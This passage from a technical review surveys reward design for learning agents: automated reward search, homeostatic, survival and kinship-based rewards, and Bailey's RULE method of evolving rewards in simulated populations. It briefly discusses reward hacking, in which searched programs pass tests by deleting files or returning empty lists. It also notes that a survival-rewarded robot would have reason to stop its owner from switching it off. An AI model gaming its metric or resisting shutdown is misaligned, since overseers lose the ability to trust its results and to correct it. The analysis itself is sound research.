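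Engineers also supply more than the metric. Niekum chose the inputs to the reward programs, and DERL's developers wrote the components. The instructions in R2E tell the model to keep each term of an unusual reward between −5 and 5 if possible, and not to write out the algebra of quaternions, a way of representing rotations. The quaternion rule has the words "Most Importantly!" beside it. Engineers probably added rules like these after earlier failures. If so, some of the trial and error has moved from writing the reward to writing the instructions.

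### Do searches overfit or exploit the metric?

A search can select a reward because it suits the particular situations used to test it. When Xu and colleagues tested each candidate from a single starting position, the final success rate fell from 86.5% to 68.4%, even though the search could then try more candidates. Their full system develops rewards on 16 starting positions, confirms improvements on a separate set of 64 and measures the final result on 64 others.

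All of those positions involved the same large box. With three other boxes that the controller had handled in training, the unchanged rewards succeeded on average 36% to 59% of the time, depending on the box. The success rate for pushing a box to a mark fell from 100% to 0% for all three. Xu and colleagues adapted the rewards by hand and raised the averages to between 79% and 89%, so people had to do part of the work that the search was meant to automate.

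For DERL, scores on the validation tasks and on separate test tasks rose together during the search, which is evidence against overfitting. But the validation tasks were of the same types as the training tasks. In one run on the household tasks, the best formulas scored about 90% in validation, while the final policy solved 65% of tasks of new types. The scores were also too noisy to rank good formulas. In one round, the model wrote the same formula three times, and the copies scored 87.5%, 89.3% and 87.9%. Much of the improvement in that run came because the model stopped writing formulas that crashed or penalised success.

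Exploiting the metric is harder to detect than overfitting, because testing on separate tasks doesn't reveal it if the same faulty metric scores them. R2E uses the same metric to choose rewards and report results. Chang and colleagues retrain with the winning reward on five random seeds, which guards against a lucky run but not against a bad metric. For a four-legged robot, the metric is forward speed, similar to the metric that led Sims's creatures to fall over.

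None of the papers on DERL, R2E and InterEvolve describes a reward that scored well by exploiting flaws in the metric. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a reward would have looked like a success. GenProg's search passed incomplete tests with programs that returned empty lists or deleted files, and the risk of such results probably grows with the size of the search. Chang and colleagues varied the number of candidates on three tasks, and scores kept rising as the search grew. If the metric had been only a proxy, the true result might eventually have started to fall, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

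An independent check would need a measure that the search never used. Xu and colleagues ran two of their evolved programs on a physical robot, one for pushing and one for kicking a box. Behavior that relied on a fault in the simulator would probably have failed there.

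## Can survival and reproduction themselves be the reward?

An automated search for a reward still needs someone to write an outer metric for each task. Animals have to survive and reproduce whatever else they do, so some researchers have tried to compute an agent's reward from its prospects of doing both. One formula could then work in many worlds, without an outer loop to discover it.

### Rewarding a return to balance

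Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities such as glucose and body temperature. Each quantity has a setpoint, the level that the body defends. The animal's drive $D$ measures how far it is from all of its setpoints:

$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

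Here $h_i$ is the current level of a quantity, $h_i^*$ is its setpoint, and $m$ and $n$ determine how steeply the drive rises. If an outcome changes the internal state from $H$ to $H + K$, the reward is the fall in drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

If $m$ is 2 and $n$ is 4, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its deficit. A forager that is 6 units short of energy has a drive of 36. A berry worth 2 units lowers it to 16, for a reward of 20. The same berry gives a reward of 4 if the forager is only 2 units short, and −4 if it is already at its setpoint. Thirst lowers the reward for food. If the forager is 6 units short of both energy and water, the berry gives a reward of only about 11.5. These effects agree with experiments in which hungrier rats worked harder for food and a shortage of calcium reduced animals' appetite for phosphorus.

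The homeostatic reward keeps an animal healthy only if the animal discounts the future. Suppose a forager with a drive of 9 lets it climb to 100 before eating enough to bring it down to 0. It receives −91 and then 100, a total of 9, the same as if it had eaten at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour earns $-91 + 90 = -1$, while eating at once still earns 9. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the policy that earns the most reward also has the smallest discounted sum of deviations from the setpoint. They suggest this as a reason why animals discount. Potential-based shaping has no such effect on the best policy because it multiplies the later potential by $\gamma$, a factor the homeostatic reward omits.

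The theory also accounts for animals that act before they have a deficit. In one experiment, rats received a signal and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats received the signal without the ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned to do the same.

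However, an animal has to judge food before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates the benefit from taste and smell, so the homeostatic reward still relies on proxies. In an older experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach, although both routes quenched their thirst. The estimate can be wrong, as when animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories. If a tasty berry worth 2 units carries an extra reward of 4, the forager in the example behaves as though its setpoint were 1 unit higher and overeats.

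### Rewarding the chance of staying alive

Drive measures distance from an ideal state, which is only indirectly related to the danger of dying. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derives a reward from that danger itself. An agent's chance of surviving many steps is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is what reinforcement learning maximises, so the reward for each step is

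$$r_t = \ln P(\text{alive at } t+1 \mid s_t)$$

A step with a 99% chance of survival has a reward of about −0.01, and one with a 50% chance has a reward of about −0.69. A single step with a 50% chance of death therefore reduces the total reward as much as 69 steps with a 1% chance.

The policy with the highest expected sum isn't always the one with the best chance of survival. Suppose a cautious plan gives a 50% chance, while a gamble leads with equal probability to a place with a 90% chance or a place with a 20% chance. The gamble gives a 55% chance overall. But the average logarithm of its survival chance is −0.86, compared with −0.69 for the cautious plan, so the learner prefers the cautious plan. Yoshida proves that the expected total reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, so training raises the guaranteed minimum.

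He tested the reward on a three-by-three grid with one item of food and one of poison. The agent's battery lost 1 point per step and gained 5 from food. The agent didn't know at first which item was which, and it never received a positive reward, even for eating. After training, it kept its battery near the best level and typically ate no poison. It lived longer than an agent acting at random, which could not last more than 25 steps.

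Yoshida assumed that the agent knows its own survival probability, and he wrote the formula for it:

$$P(\text{alive}) = e^{-(E-60)^2/1000} \times \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{after eating poison} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the battery level. The logarithm of the battery term is $-(E-60)^2/1000$, which is a squared deficit with a setpoint of 60. By Keramati and Gutkin's proof, penalising this deficit at every step and rewarding each reduction in it favour the same policy, as long as the agent discounts the future. The derivation therefore explains how to convert the odds of survival into a reward, but a person still had to supply the odds. Yoshida suggests that evolution could supply them in nature. He also cautions that his reward may not be the best one for learning quickly, much as Singh and colleagues found for rewards based directly on fitness.

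Learning about death is easier in a simulation because an agent can die thousands of times. Animals have to learn which states are dangerous without reaching the worst of them. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their setpoint and could move one unit at a time. None strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 steps, because every move away from the setpoint brought a penalty. Such a penalty works when danger grows gradually, but a forager can't tell from its energy level that it is walking towards a cliff.

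### Who decides what the body needs?

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, gave the homeostatic reward to a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints. It had to learn to walk and balance two nutrients, and it died if the level of either went too low or too high. By changing the animal's metabolism, they reproduced three ways real animals compromise when their food contains the wrong mixture of nutrients. In the version where the body could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a lack of the other, the animal ate too much of one and too little of the other by equal amounts.

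The reward formula was the same for every metabolism, but the designers chose the setpoints and the metabolic rates. They also added small penalties for leaning over and for using the joints forcefully, which made training easier. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that setpoints are not arbitrary, since a body needs them to stay viable. That is true of animals, but the nutrients in the work by Yoshida and colleagues were invented, so the designers decided what the body needed. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) considers rewards based on a probability of survival or a measure of well-being, and likewise notes that such a system needs a definition of its internal environment.

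Survival also leaves out much of fitness. Keramati and Gutkin accept that survival is a means to reproduction, for which some parents sacrifice themselves. They also accept that their theory doesn't yet cover social rewards or novelty. In *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, Teichmann, Alonso and Broom calculate how nourishing prey must be for a predator population to stay stable. But they say the general relationship between reward and fitness has still to be established.

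### Counting the living relatives

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) proposes a method called Evolution via Evolutionary Reward, in which the reward includes reproduction. The reward counts copies of the agent's genes and is fixed from the start, whereas rewards that mutate across generations, like those of Kanagawa and Doya's foragers, may come to match fitness slowly or not at all.

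Each agent carries a genome $g$ of $N$ genes, written as whole numbers. The kinship between agents $i$ and $j$ is the share of positions at which their genes match:

$$k(g^i, g^j) = \frac{\text{number of matching positions}}{N}$$

The genomes (3, 1, 4, 2) and (3, 1, 5, 6) match at two of four positions, so their kinship is 0.5. At each step that agent $i$ survives, its reward is its total kinship with every living agent, including itself:

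$$r_t^i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}_{t+1}} k(g^i, g^j)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$ is the set of agents alive at the next step. If the agent is dead from time $T$ onwards, its last reward covers everything that happens to its genes afterwards:

$$r_{T-1}^i = \sum_{t=T}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-T} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}_t} k(g^i, g^j)$$

Suppose a parent is too old to have more offspring and has three children, each with a kinship of 0.5. At each step, the parent earns 1 for being alive and 0.5 for each living child. If all four can live, it earns 2.5 per step and has no reason to die. But suppose there is only enough food to keep either the parent or the children alive for ten more steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the parent earns a discounted total of about 6.5 if it eats the food and 9.8 if it leaves the food for the children. With two children it would be indifferent, which matches J.B.S. Haldane's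 joke that he would die for two brothers or eight first cousins.

Computing the last reward exactly would require running the simulation on after each death. In a world that can feed at most 100 agents, with $\gamma = 0.9$, it would take 88 more steps to get within 0.1 of the true total. Abrantes and colleagues instead estimate it from the value functions of the surviving relatives:

$$\hat r_{T-1}^i = \frac{\sum_j k(g^i, g^j)\,Q^j}{\sum_j k(g^i, g^j)}$$

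where $Q^j$ is the future reward predicted for relative $j$. If one survivor has a kinship of 1 and a value of 20, and another has a kinship of 0.5 and a value of 14, the estimate is $(20 + 7)/1.5 = 18$. If no relatives survive, it is zero.

The estimate makes sense for exact copies, because they all count the same family, but it is less accurate for partial relatives. Each of the three children counts itself as 1 and each sibling as about 0.5, for a total of 2 per step, but the three together are worth only 1.5 to the parent. The parent's estimate would therefore be too high even if the children's own values were accurate.

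### From killing relatives to feeding them

Abrantes and colleagues tested the reward in two versions of a 50-by-50 grid world. Agents eat one unit of food per step and die of old age after 50 steps. They can attack neighbours, and a killer gets half of its victim's stored food. In the asexual version, five founders each carry one unique gene and their offspring are exact copies, so kinship is always 1 or 0. Each founder's family has its own policy. An agent can reproduce between the ages of 5 and 40 if it has more than 20 units of food, 10 of which go to the newborn.

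The agents' behaviour went through four phases:

| Phase | What the agents learned | What happened to the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To survive, and to attack every agent they met | Very few births |
| 2 | To gather enough food to reproduce | Births rose quickly, but relatives often killed each other and lives became shorter |
| 3 | To recognise relatives and spare them | Lives reached their longest |
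| 4 | When old and infertile, to let younger relatives eat them | The population grew, while lives became shorter |

The last phase resembles the example of the parent. An infertile agent with 20 units of food can pass on 10, as much as a newborn receives. When Abrantes and colleagues blocked all attacks within one family, that family became smaller, so the sacrifices had helped its gene spread. They report that blocking attacks before the fourth phase had the opposite effect.

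Abrantes and colleagues then compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws many sets of policy weights at random, scores each set, and shifts later draws towards the best ones. At first, they measured fitness by adding up the number of living family members over time. Once the agents could survive and reproduce, they measured it by the family's size after 500 steps instead. They had run into the bootstrap problem and got the search past it by changing the fitness function by hand.

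The evolutionary reward produced larger populations, longer lives and more births than CMA-ES did. Families trained by CMA-ES moved diagonally across the world in a line, which gave food time to regrow before they returned. This worked when a family was alone, but when the two best families from each method shared a world, those trained by CMA-ES quickly died out.

This comparison is weak evidence that the reward made the difference. Abrantes and colleagues note that CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where rivals also learn. CMA-ES also had to use a small neural network, because its computing time grows with the square of the number of weights, and they gave their own method the same small network. They averaged results over 20 or 90 test episodes but don't say how many times they trained each method from scratch. More test episodes with the same trained agents can't show whether another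 training run would produce similar agents.

They measured progress mainly by population size, reasoning that fitter agents use the world's resources more fully. The contest between families was a better test. In the asexual world, an agent's reward is the size of its family, so population size is close to what the method was trained to increase. The diagonal swarms also show that a strategy can support a stable population and still lose to competitors.

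In the sexual version, agents have 32 genes, and each child gets half its genes from each parent. To breed, an agent has to stand next to another, which is risky because strangers often attack. The agents learned to gather in one part of the map once they were fertile, and the founders' genes survived better as training went on. Abrantes and colleagues did not test CMA-ES on this version.

### Cooperation between partial relatives

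Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, doubt that these results clearly show anything beyond cooperation within teams. They studied partial kinship in a simpler setting. Each agent receives its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by genetic similarity $h$, which they calculate in the same way as kinship:

$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h(g_i, g_j)\,r_j$$

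The name refers to inclusive fitness, the biological idea that helping relatives also helps copies of one's own genes. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by $c$ and raises the other player's by $b$. An agent that counts only its own payoff should never cooperate. Under the inclusive reward, cooperating changes its reward by $hb - c$, so it should cooperate whenever $hb > c$. This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain altruism between relatives. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, an agent should help anyone who shares more than a third of its genes.

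Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 agents, one for each possible genome of six two-valued genes. The agents could recognise each opponent but could not see its genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them was above the threshold predicted by Hamilton's rule. Without the inclusive reward, none of them cooperated. This result follows from the arithmetic, so the experiment mainly confirms that simple learners can find the answer by trial and error.

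In another experiment, agents couldn't tell opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. They lived in eight communities, and members of each community shared a genome. Cooperation was more common when most of an agent's connections were within its own community, where its help usually went to agents with the same genome. Cooperation was less common without the inclusive reward, but it didn't always disappear.

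None of these agents were born, moved or died. Rosseau and colleagues only propose the next step, which is to use the reward in *Neural MMO*, a game world where agents gather food and water, fight and would be able to reproduce. There they plan to compare three rewards. For an agent whose only relatives are exact copies, the rewards would be:

| Change in family size | Longevity reward | Replication reward | Combined reward |
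|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 to 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The longevity reward depends only on whether the genome still exists, so a large family helps only by making the genome less likely to die out. Abrantes and colleagues used the combined reward. The replication reward is the change in the combined reward from one step to the next, just as the homeostatic reward is a change in drive. With discounting, the replication and combined rewards therefore favour the same policies if both also count what happens after the agent's death. Any difference between them in an experiment would come from how easily agents learn from each.

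Rosseau and colleagues expect such agents to develop social strategies more complex than loyalty to a team. If A shares 60% of its genes with B and with C, but B and C share only 20%, A might mediate between them or join one against the other. The researchers have not yet tested either prediction.

Counting expected copies can also favour reckless strategies. If a family triples with probability one half and otherwise dies out, its expected size grows by half in each generation. After ten generations, its expected size is about 58 times the original, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving that long. Abrantes and colleagues suggest that future work should instead reward the logarithm of the family's growth, which would heavily penalise the risk of extinction.

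### What the simulator has to count

An agent could not compute the evolutionary reward by itself. It would have to know every living agent's genes, including those of agents it has never met, and receive its last reward after dying. Abrantes and colleagues describe the reward as "given by God" and therefore possible only in a simulation. In their experiments, the simulator also gave each agent its degree of relatedness to those nearby, the size of its family and the number of agents alive. Kanagawa and Doya's foragers can compute their reward using only their own senses and inherited weights.

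In the simulations in *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance* (2025), one of three competing species learns how to maximise its own population. The value function belongs to the whole species, and individuals act on this shared information without counting or learning anything themselves. The method still needs something that can observe the whole population.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a copy. In Abrantes and colleagues' worlds, genes don't encode the policy. They affect behaviour only through the reward and what agents observe about kinship. In the sexual version, all agents share a single policy, so the competing genes are labels on agents that follow the same rules. Two agents could therefore have the same policy and a kinship of zero. A designer who wanted to preserve good behaviour would have to define kinship by the policy, which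 Abrantes and colleagues leave for future work.

Even with perfect counting, the reward is hard to learn from, because it changes only when an agent is born or dies. A family that forages badly loses no reward until its members start to starve. In a family of 100 exact copies, an agent earns about 100 per step whatever it does, and its own death reduces this by only 1. Abrantes and colleagues therefore sometimes replaced the count of living relatives with the food those relatives had just collected, again weighted by kinship. They used this denser reward for their main account of the four phases and for the sexual world, but not for the comparison with CMA-ES. With the original reward, the same phases appeared less smoothly. The denser reward meant that the designers had again specified a taste for food, which Kanagawa and Doya's foragers had evolved on their own. That taste could be the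 wrong one in a world with plenty of food but little space to breed.

### Making survival useful to people

Engineers usually want agents to do more than survive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes homeostatic rewards for autonomous robots, and Yoshida and colleagues mention household robots, which have to do housework and keep themselves charged and cool. A survival reward naturally covers charging and cooling, but it covers housework only if the robot's survival depends on it, for example because its owner recharges it after it has cleaned the kitchen. The owner then has to judge whether the kitchen is clean, and the robot could survive equally well by finding another socket. A robot rewarded for staying alive would also have a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, a danger Byrnes expects from agents that plan well.

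Rewarding replication creates the same dependence on how people arrange the world. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models copies of an AI agent that choose between acting on a task objective and acting on a conduct objective. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose it replicate, and the rest leave no copies. If the environment rewards the task action 90% of the time, a lineage that always chose that action would die out the first time the environment rewarded conduct. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if each copy chooses the task action with probability 0.9 and the conduct action otherwise. Agents that maximised their lineage's growth would therefore act on the conduct objective only as often as their environment rewarded it, and people who wanted them to do so more often would have to change the environment.

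## Can a population revise its own rewards as conditions change?

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, inherited rewards changed only by random mutation, so a population was slow to replace a reward that had become harmful. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation (RULE), a method in which each mother adjusts the rewards she passes on based on her own experience.

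Bailey's agents, called Ents, are simulated balls that live for up to 200 seconds in a world with gravity and collisions. They eat plants and use energy to live and move. No fitness function ranks them. An Ent that is large enough and has enough stored energy can become ready to reproduce, and it then has a child when another Ent touches it.

An Ent's reward at each step is

$$R = \theta_{\text{food}}\,f + \theta_{\text{birth}}\,b + \theta_{\text{pain}}\,p + \sum_{j=1}^{4}\theta_j\,\Delta C_j$$

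where $f$ is the mass of food it eats, $b$ is the number of offspring it produces, and $p$ is pain from collisions, bites or an early death. $\Delta C_j$ is the change in its holdings of each of four "currencies", which Ents can give to one another. The experiments concern only the fourth, coins that drop into the world every 10 seconds. The formula has seven coefficients, written $\theta$. The one for pain stays at −1, and RULE changes the other six.

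### What a mother passes on

Each Ent inherits its coefficients from its mother, along with a table of expected totals. For each component of the reward, the table gives the amount that an Ent should have accumulated by a certain age, in bands of 20 seconds. In outline, RULE works like this:

```
throughout life:
    for each component, add up the reward received so far

at each birth:
    look up the expected totals for the mother's age
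    for each component except pain:
        if her total is above the expected total:
            raise the coefficient by one step
            raise the expected total by one step
        if her total is below it:
            lower the coefficient by one step
            lower the expected total by one step
    give the child the new coefficients and expected totals
```

Suppose a mother gives birth at 90 seconds with a total coin reward of 2.4, when the expected total was 3. Her coin coefficient is 0.3 and the step for coins is 0.0114, so her child inherits a coin coefficient of 0.2886. If she has had more food reward than expected, the child also inherits a higher food coefficient. Each coefficient changes by a fixed step, however far the mother's total is from the expected one. In Bailey's pseudocode, the mother's own coefficients change too, so the steps from several births add up.

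The expected total has to change in proportion to the coefficient. Suppose a mother collects 10 coins at 0.3 each, for a total of 3, and her daughter inherits a coefficient of 0.29. If the daughter also collects 10 coins, her total is 2.9. If the expected total has fallen only to 2.95, she is below it and lowers the coefficient again, although she behaved exactly as her mother did. This feedback may explain why Bailey found that large steps always drove coefficients to their minimum or maximum. He kept the steps below the size at which this happened.

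### How selection sets the direction

Under RULE, a mother Ent who has collected more coins than expected makes coins more rewarding for her child, even if she nearly starved while collecting them. RULE doesn't check whether collecting coins is good for an Ent, so the adjustments help the population only because some Ents have more children than others.

Suppose that half of the Ents collect more coins than expected and half collect fewer. Collecting takes time away from eating and mating, so the collectors leave 0.8 offspring each on average and the abstainers leave 1.2. In a population of 100, 40 births raise the coin coefficient by a step and 60 lower it. The average change per birth is

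$$\frac{40 - 60}{100} = -0.2 \text{ steps}$$

At that rate, the coefficient would take about 120 generations to fall from 0.3 to 0.03. If collecting coins didn't affect the number of offspring, the steps up and down would cancel out.

All Ents share one policy, which reinforcement learning keeps updating from everyone's experience. An Ent doesn't observe its own coefficients, so one with a high coin coefficient acts just like one with a low coefficient in the same situation. The coefficients affect behaviour only through the pooled rewards that train the shared policy. Ents still collect different numbers of coins because of chance and because they live in different places. Children appear next to their mothers, so they start life in similar surroundings.

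Bailey describes the process as "effectively a majority vote", which fits better than calling it an estimate of fitness. To estimate fitness, a rule would have to relate what an Ent did to how long it lived or how many offspring it had. RULE adds up an Ent's rewards for reproducing, but uses the total only to adjust the reward for reproducing. A mother who had many children and few coins lowers the coin coefficient more often than a mother who had one child and few coins, but no further at each birth.

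RULE is simple to compute because a mother needs only her own totals, her age and the values she inherited, whereas a reward based on kinship requires the simulator to count living relatives. But each birth is weak evidence about any single component. A mother who found plenty of food and happened to collect many coins raises both coefficients, although only the food helped her.

### The coin experiments

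Coins are useless to the Ents, but Bailey gave each coin a starting reward of 0.3 so that the Ents would learn to collect them. He first tested constant supplies of coins, without learning or changes to the rewards. Populations were unaffected by up to 30 coins every 10 seconds and always died out with 50 or more.

In the main experiment, the supply started at 10 coins every 10 seconds and rose steadily, to either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds. Runs lasted up to 20,000 seconds. Some conditions also let the Ents' bodies evolve, so that traits such as size and lifespan could mutate. The table shows how many populations survived, or how long they lasted on average if none did:

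| What could change | Slower increase in coins | Faster increase in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) |
| Bodies | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) |
| Policy | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) |
| Policy and bodies | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) |
| Policy and rewards (RULE) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Policy, rewards and bodies | 9 of 12 (75%) | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) |

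Every population with fixed rewards died out. As their numbers fell, each remaining Ent had more coins within reach, which sped up the decline. With RULE and unchanging bodies, most populations survived, and the coin coefficient fell to 0.03 or 0.04 by the end. The coefficients for food and reproduction hardly changed. Ents still picked up nearby coins, but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

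The fixed-reward learners discounted future rewards heavily, which weakens the comparison. Their discount factor was 0.99 per step, with 50 steps per second, so a penalty of 1 for starving 10 seconds later counted as only about 0.007, compared with 0.3 for picking up a coin now. Bailey accepts that collecting fewer coins could have earned these populations more reward, but says they died out before learning to do so. Learners that discounted the future less might have survived with the original rewards, but he didn't test any.

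He also didn't compare RULE with random mutation of the rewards, because the coefficients could not mutate even when bodies evolved. Mutation would have been at a disadvantage in this world anyway, because all Ents share a policy. An Ent with a better coefficient would not have behaved any better than its neighbours, so selection would not have favoured it.

Letting bodies evolve made populations die out sooner in all four comparisons without RULE. With RULE and the faster increase in coins, 10 of 12 populations survived when bodies were fixed, and none survived when bodies could evolve. Bailey suggests that random changes to a body more often do serious harm than good, and that the harm comes too quickly for the rewards to adjust.

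When the coin supply rose more slowly, evolving bodies led to the largest populations in any of the experiments. The Ents became smaller and shorter-lived, and they reproduced at a much lower weight. These changes let them keep their useless habit of collecting coins without dying out, and eventually there were enough of them to collect nearly all the coins.

The Ents might be able to game their own rewards. Collecting more coins than expected raises the coin reward, which trains the policy to collect more coins, which could raise the reward again. Bailey found no steady rise in the coefficients under constant conditions, and he suggests that the need to survive limits this feedback. He leaves open whether this would hold in a more complex world.

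### Vitamins, poisons and unfamiliar items

Bailey then made coins matter directly. Picking one up changed an Ent's stored energy and multiplied its chance of becoming ready to reproduce. The coin coefficient again started at 0.3, RULE was on and bodies didn't evolve:

| Item | Energy | Chance of reproducing | Increase in supply | Populations that survived | Final coin coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
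| Stronger vitamin | +10 | × 5 | Faster | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |
| Weaker vitamin | +0.5 | × 1.25 | Faster | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |
| Weaker poison | −0.5 | × 0.5 | Slower | 9 of 12 | 0.01 |
| Stronger poison | −2 | × 0.1 | Faster | 0 of 12 | None survived |

With the stronger vitamin, the coefficient reached its maximum of 1 in about 4,000 seconds, and with the weaker one in about 8,000. The food coefficient meanwhile fell to 0.13 and 0.04 respectively, and the Ents ate much less ordinary food. These populations had come to depend on the vitamins, and Bailey didn't test whether they could have changed back if the supply had stopped.

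All 12 populations given the stronger poison died out, after about 5,000 seconds on average. The cause is unclear, because Bailey blames the faster supply, and a figure caption lists the weaker poison for runs at that rate. If the results table is right, these runs differed from the surviving ones in both poison strength and supply rate, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. In either case, the Ents started with a strong habit of collecting the poison, which killed them before there had been enough births to lower the reward.

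The coin coefficient could go as low as −1, yet with the weaker poison it settled just above zero, probably because of the rule itself. Suppose the coefficient were −0.1 and the expected total −0.5, which is the reward for five doses of poison. A mother who had taken only one dose would have a total of −0.1, which is above −0.5, so she would raise the coefficient towards zero. A mother who had taken ten doses would lower it. Since the careful mothers have more children, the coefficient would tend to rise until poison was no longer unpleasant. So although RULE can remove a harmful taste, it also tends to undo a useful dislike. The surviving Ents still avoided poison, presumably because of its effects on their other rewards.

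In a final test, Bailey trained a population that had never seen coins and set its coin coefficient to 0.001. When he introduced ordinary coins, the coefficient stayed near zero and the Ents ignored them. When he introduced vitamins instead, a few Ents picked some up by chance, and the coefficient began to rise after about 2,000 seconds and reached its maximum at about 15,000. He describes one run with each item, so the test shows that RULE can activate an unused reward, but not how reliably it does so.

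Passing on what parents have learned can also be a handicap. In *Learning and Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano describe experiments in which such Lamarckian inheritance did far better than Darwinian inheritance in a stable environment and much worse in a changing one. Bailey's Ents inherit a policy learned by the whole population and a reward adjusted by their mothers, and they coped with change in most of his runs. The difference may be that the Ents keep learning throughout life and that each birth changes the rewards only slightly. But such small changes also limit how quickly a population can respond, and the poison runs may be an example of this.

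### Networks that teach themselves

RULE changes the reward between generations. In the 1990s, Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi evolved robots that produced their own learning signal during their lifetimes. Nolfi and Floreano explain that an agent's sensors constantly supply information, but the readings don't directly show how well the agent is doing. Evolution can produce a mechanism that turns these readings into a learning signal.

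Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Robustness in the long run*, describe the design, known as an auto-teaching network. Each robot inherits two small neural networks that receive the same sensor readings. One stays fixed and produces target outputs. The other controls the robot, and a learning algorithm keeps moving its outputs towards the targets. In the simplest form, each connection weight $w$ changes by

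$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(\text{target} - \text{output})\,x$$

where $x$ is the sensor reading and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the reading is 1, the controller's output is 0.5, the target is 0.8 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.03.

This signal specifies what the output should have been, which a reward does not. Evolution selects both networks together, so the fixed one doesn't have to be able to control the robot well itself, as long as it changes the controller in a useful direction from its inherited starting point. In Nolfi and Parisi's experiment, robots searched for a small target that their sensors couldn't detect, and they adapted when the walls changed from black to white.

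Godzik and colleagues could not fully reproduce this work in simulation. A robot's score depended so heavily on where it and the target started that even the best robots never came close to their earlier scores when retested. The researchers got near the original results only when they tested each robot ten times and took the best score.

The robots then ran for 1,000 trials, whereas each life during evolution had lasted 10. Hitting a wall had ended a trial with no points. In the longer run, the best robots hit a wall in about 400 trials on average. The most reliable one crashed 142 times, and another began crashing immediately after its tenth trial. The fixed network kept changing the controller after the tenth trial, but the effects of those later changes had played no part in selection.

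As an alternative, Godzik and colleagues evolved a second network that predicted the robot's next sensor readings. The learning algorithm used the prediction errors to adjust both networks. The robot could check every prediction against the world one step later, however long it had been running. In 8 of 11 runs, the best robot completed 1,000 trials without crashing, and these eight also ran for up to 50,000 trials without a crash. The other three started hitting dark walls after 700 to 800 trials. However, accurate prediction isn't a goal in itself, and the researchers still used a fitness function that rewarded reaching the target.

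Other agents have learned without a reward or a target output. *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) describes a simulation by Todd and Miller in which underwater creatures had to decide whether to eat what floated past, with no feedback to distinguish food from poison. Evolution combined with Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, did better than either alone.

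RULE avoids the sudden end of testing that let the auto-teaching robots fail, because Ents keep reproducing and dying for as long as the simulation runs. A smaller problem remains in that a reward harmful only in old age could persist, because what happens to an Ent after its last birth doesn't affect the rewards it passes on.

### What Bailey still had to choose

RULE can change the size of a reward but cannot add a new one. When Bailey turned coins into vitamins, picking them up could become rewarding because the formula already had a coefficient for coins. Picking up a new object with no term in the formula would have earned nothing, however useful the object was. Bailey suggests adding a term whenever Ents meet something sufficiently surprising, but he hasn't worked out how to do this.

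He found the starting rewards and body traits by trial and error, as most designers do. During initial training, he restarted the world whenever the population died out, until the Ents learned to eat and reproduce well enough to persist. He then ran that population for another 10,000 seconds to measure the expected totals. RULE therefore started from a reward function that already worked, and nobody has shown that it could build one from random coefficients.

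Bailey fixed the pain coefficient to give the other coefficients a stable scale. This also protects the Ents from the problem RULE has with negative rewards. If RULE could adjust the pain coefficient, mothers who had suffered less than expected would make pain less unpleasant for their children. These mothers often have the most children, so the population could gradually lose its dislike of injury.

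The designer also chooses the step sizes. Bailey set the steps for the expected totals to suit adjustment over about 25 generations, and noted that this number could evolve instead. Larger steps would suit faster changes, but they can make the coefficients unstable.

The physics of the world also has to be right. In an early version, Bailey accidentally reversed a sign in the calculation of energy used for movement, and the Ents learned to gain energy by racing backwards in tight circles instead of eating. RULE could not have corrected this, because Ents that raced in circles really did have more energy for reproduction.

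Engineers also can't read a population's needs directly from its revised reward coefficients. Bailey imagines a population whose food reward rises to the maximum while the others fall. This could mean that food had become the key to survival, or that eating helped mainly by starving a rival species that competed for space. In the second case, some other behaviour could have worked equally well.

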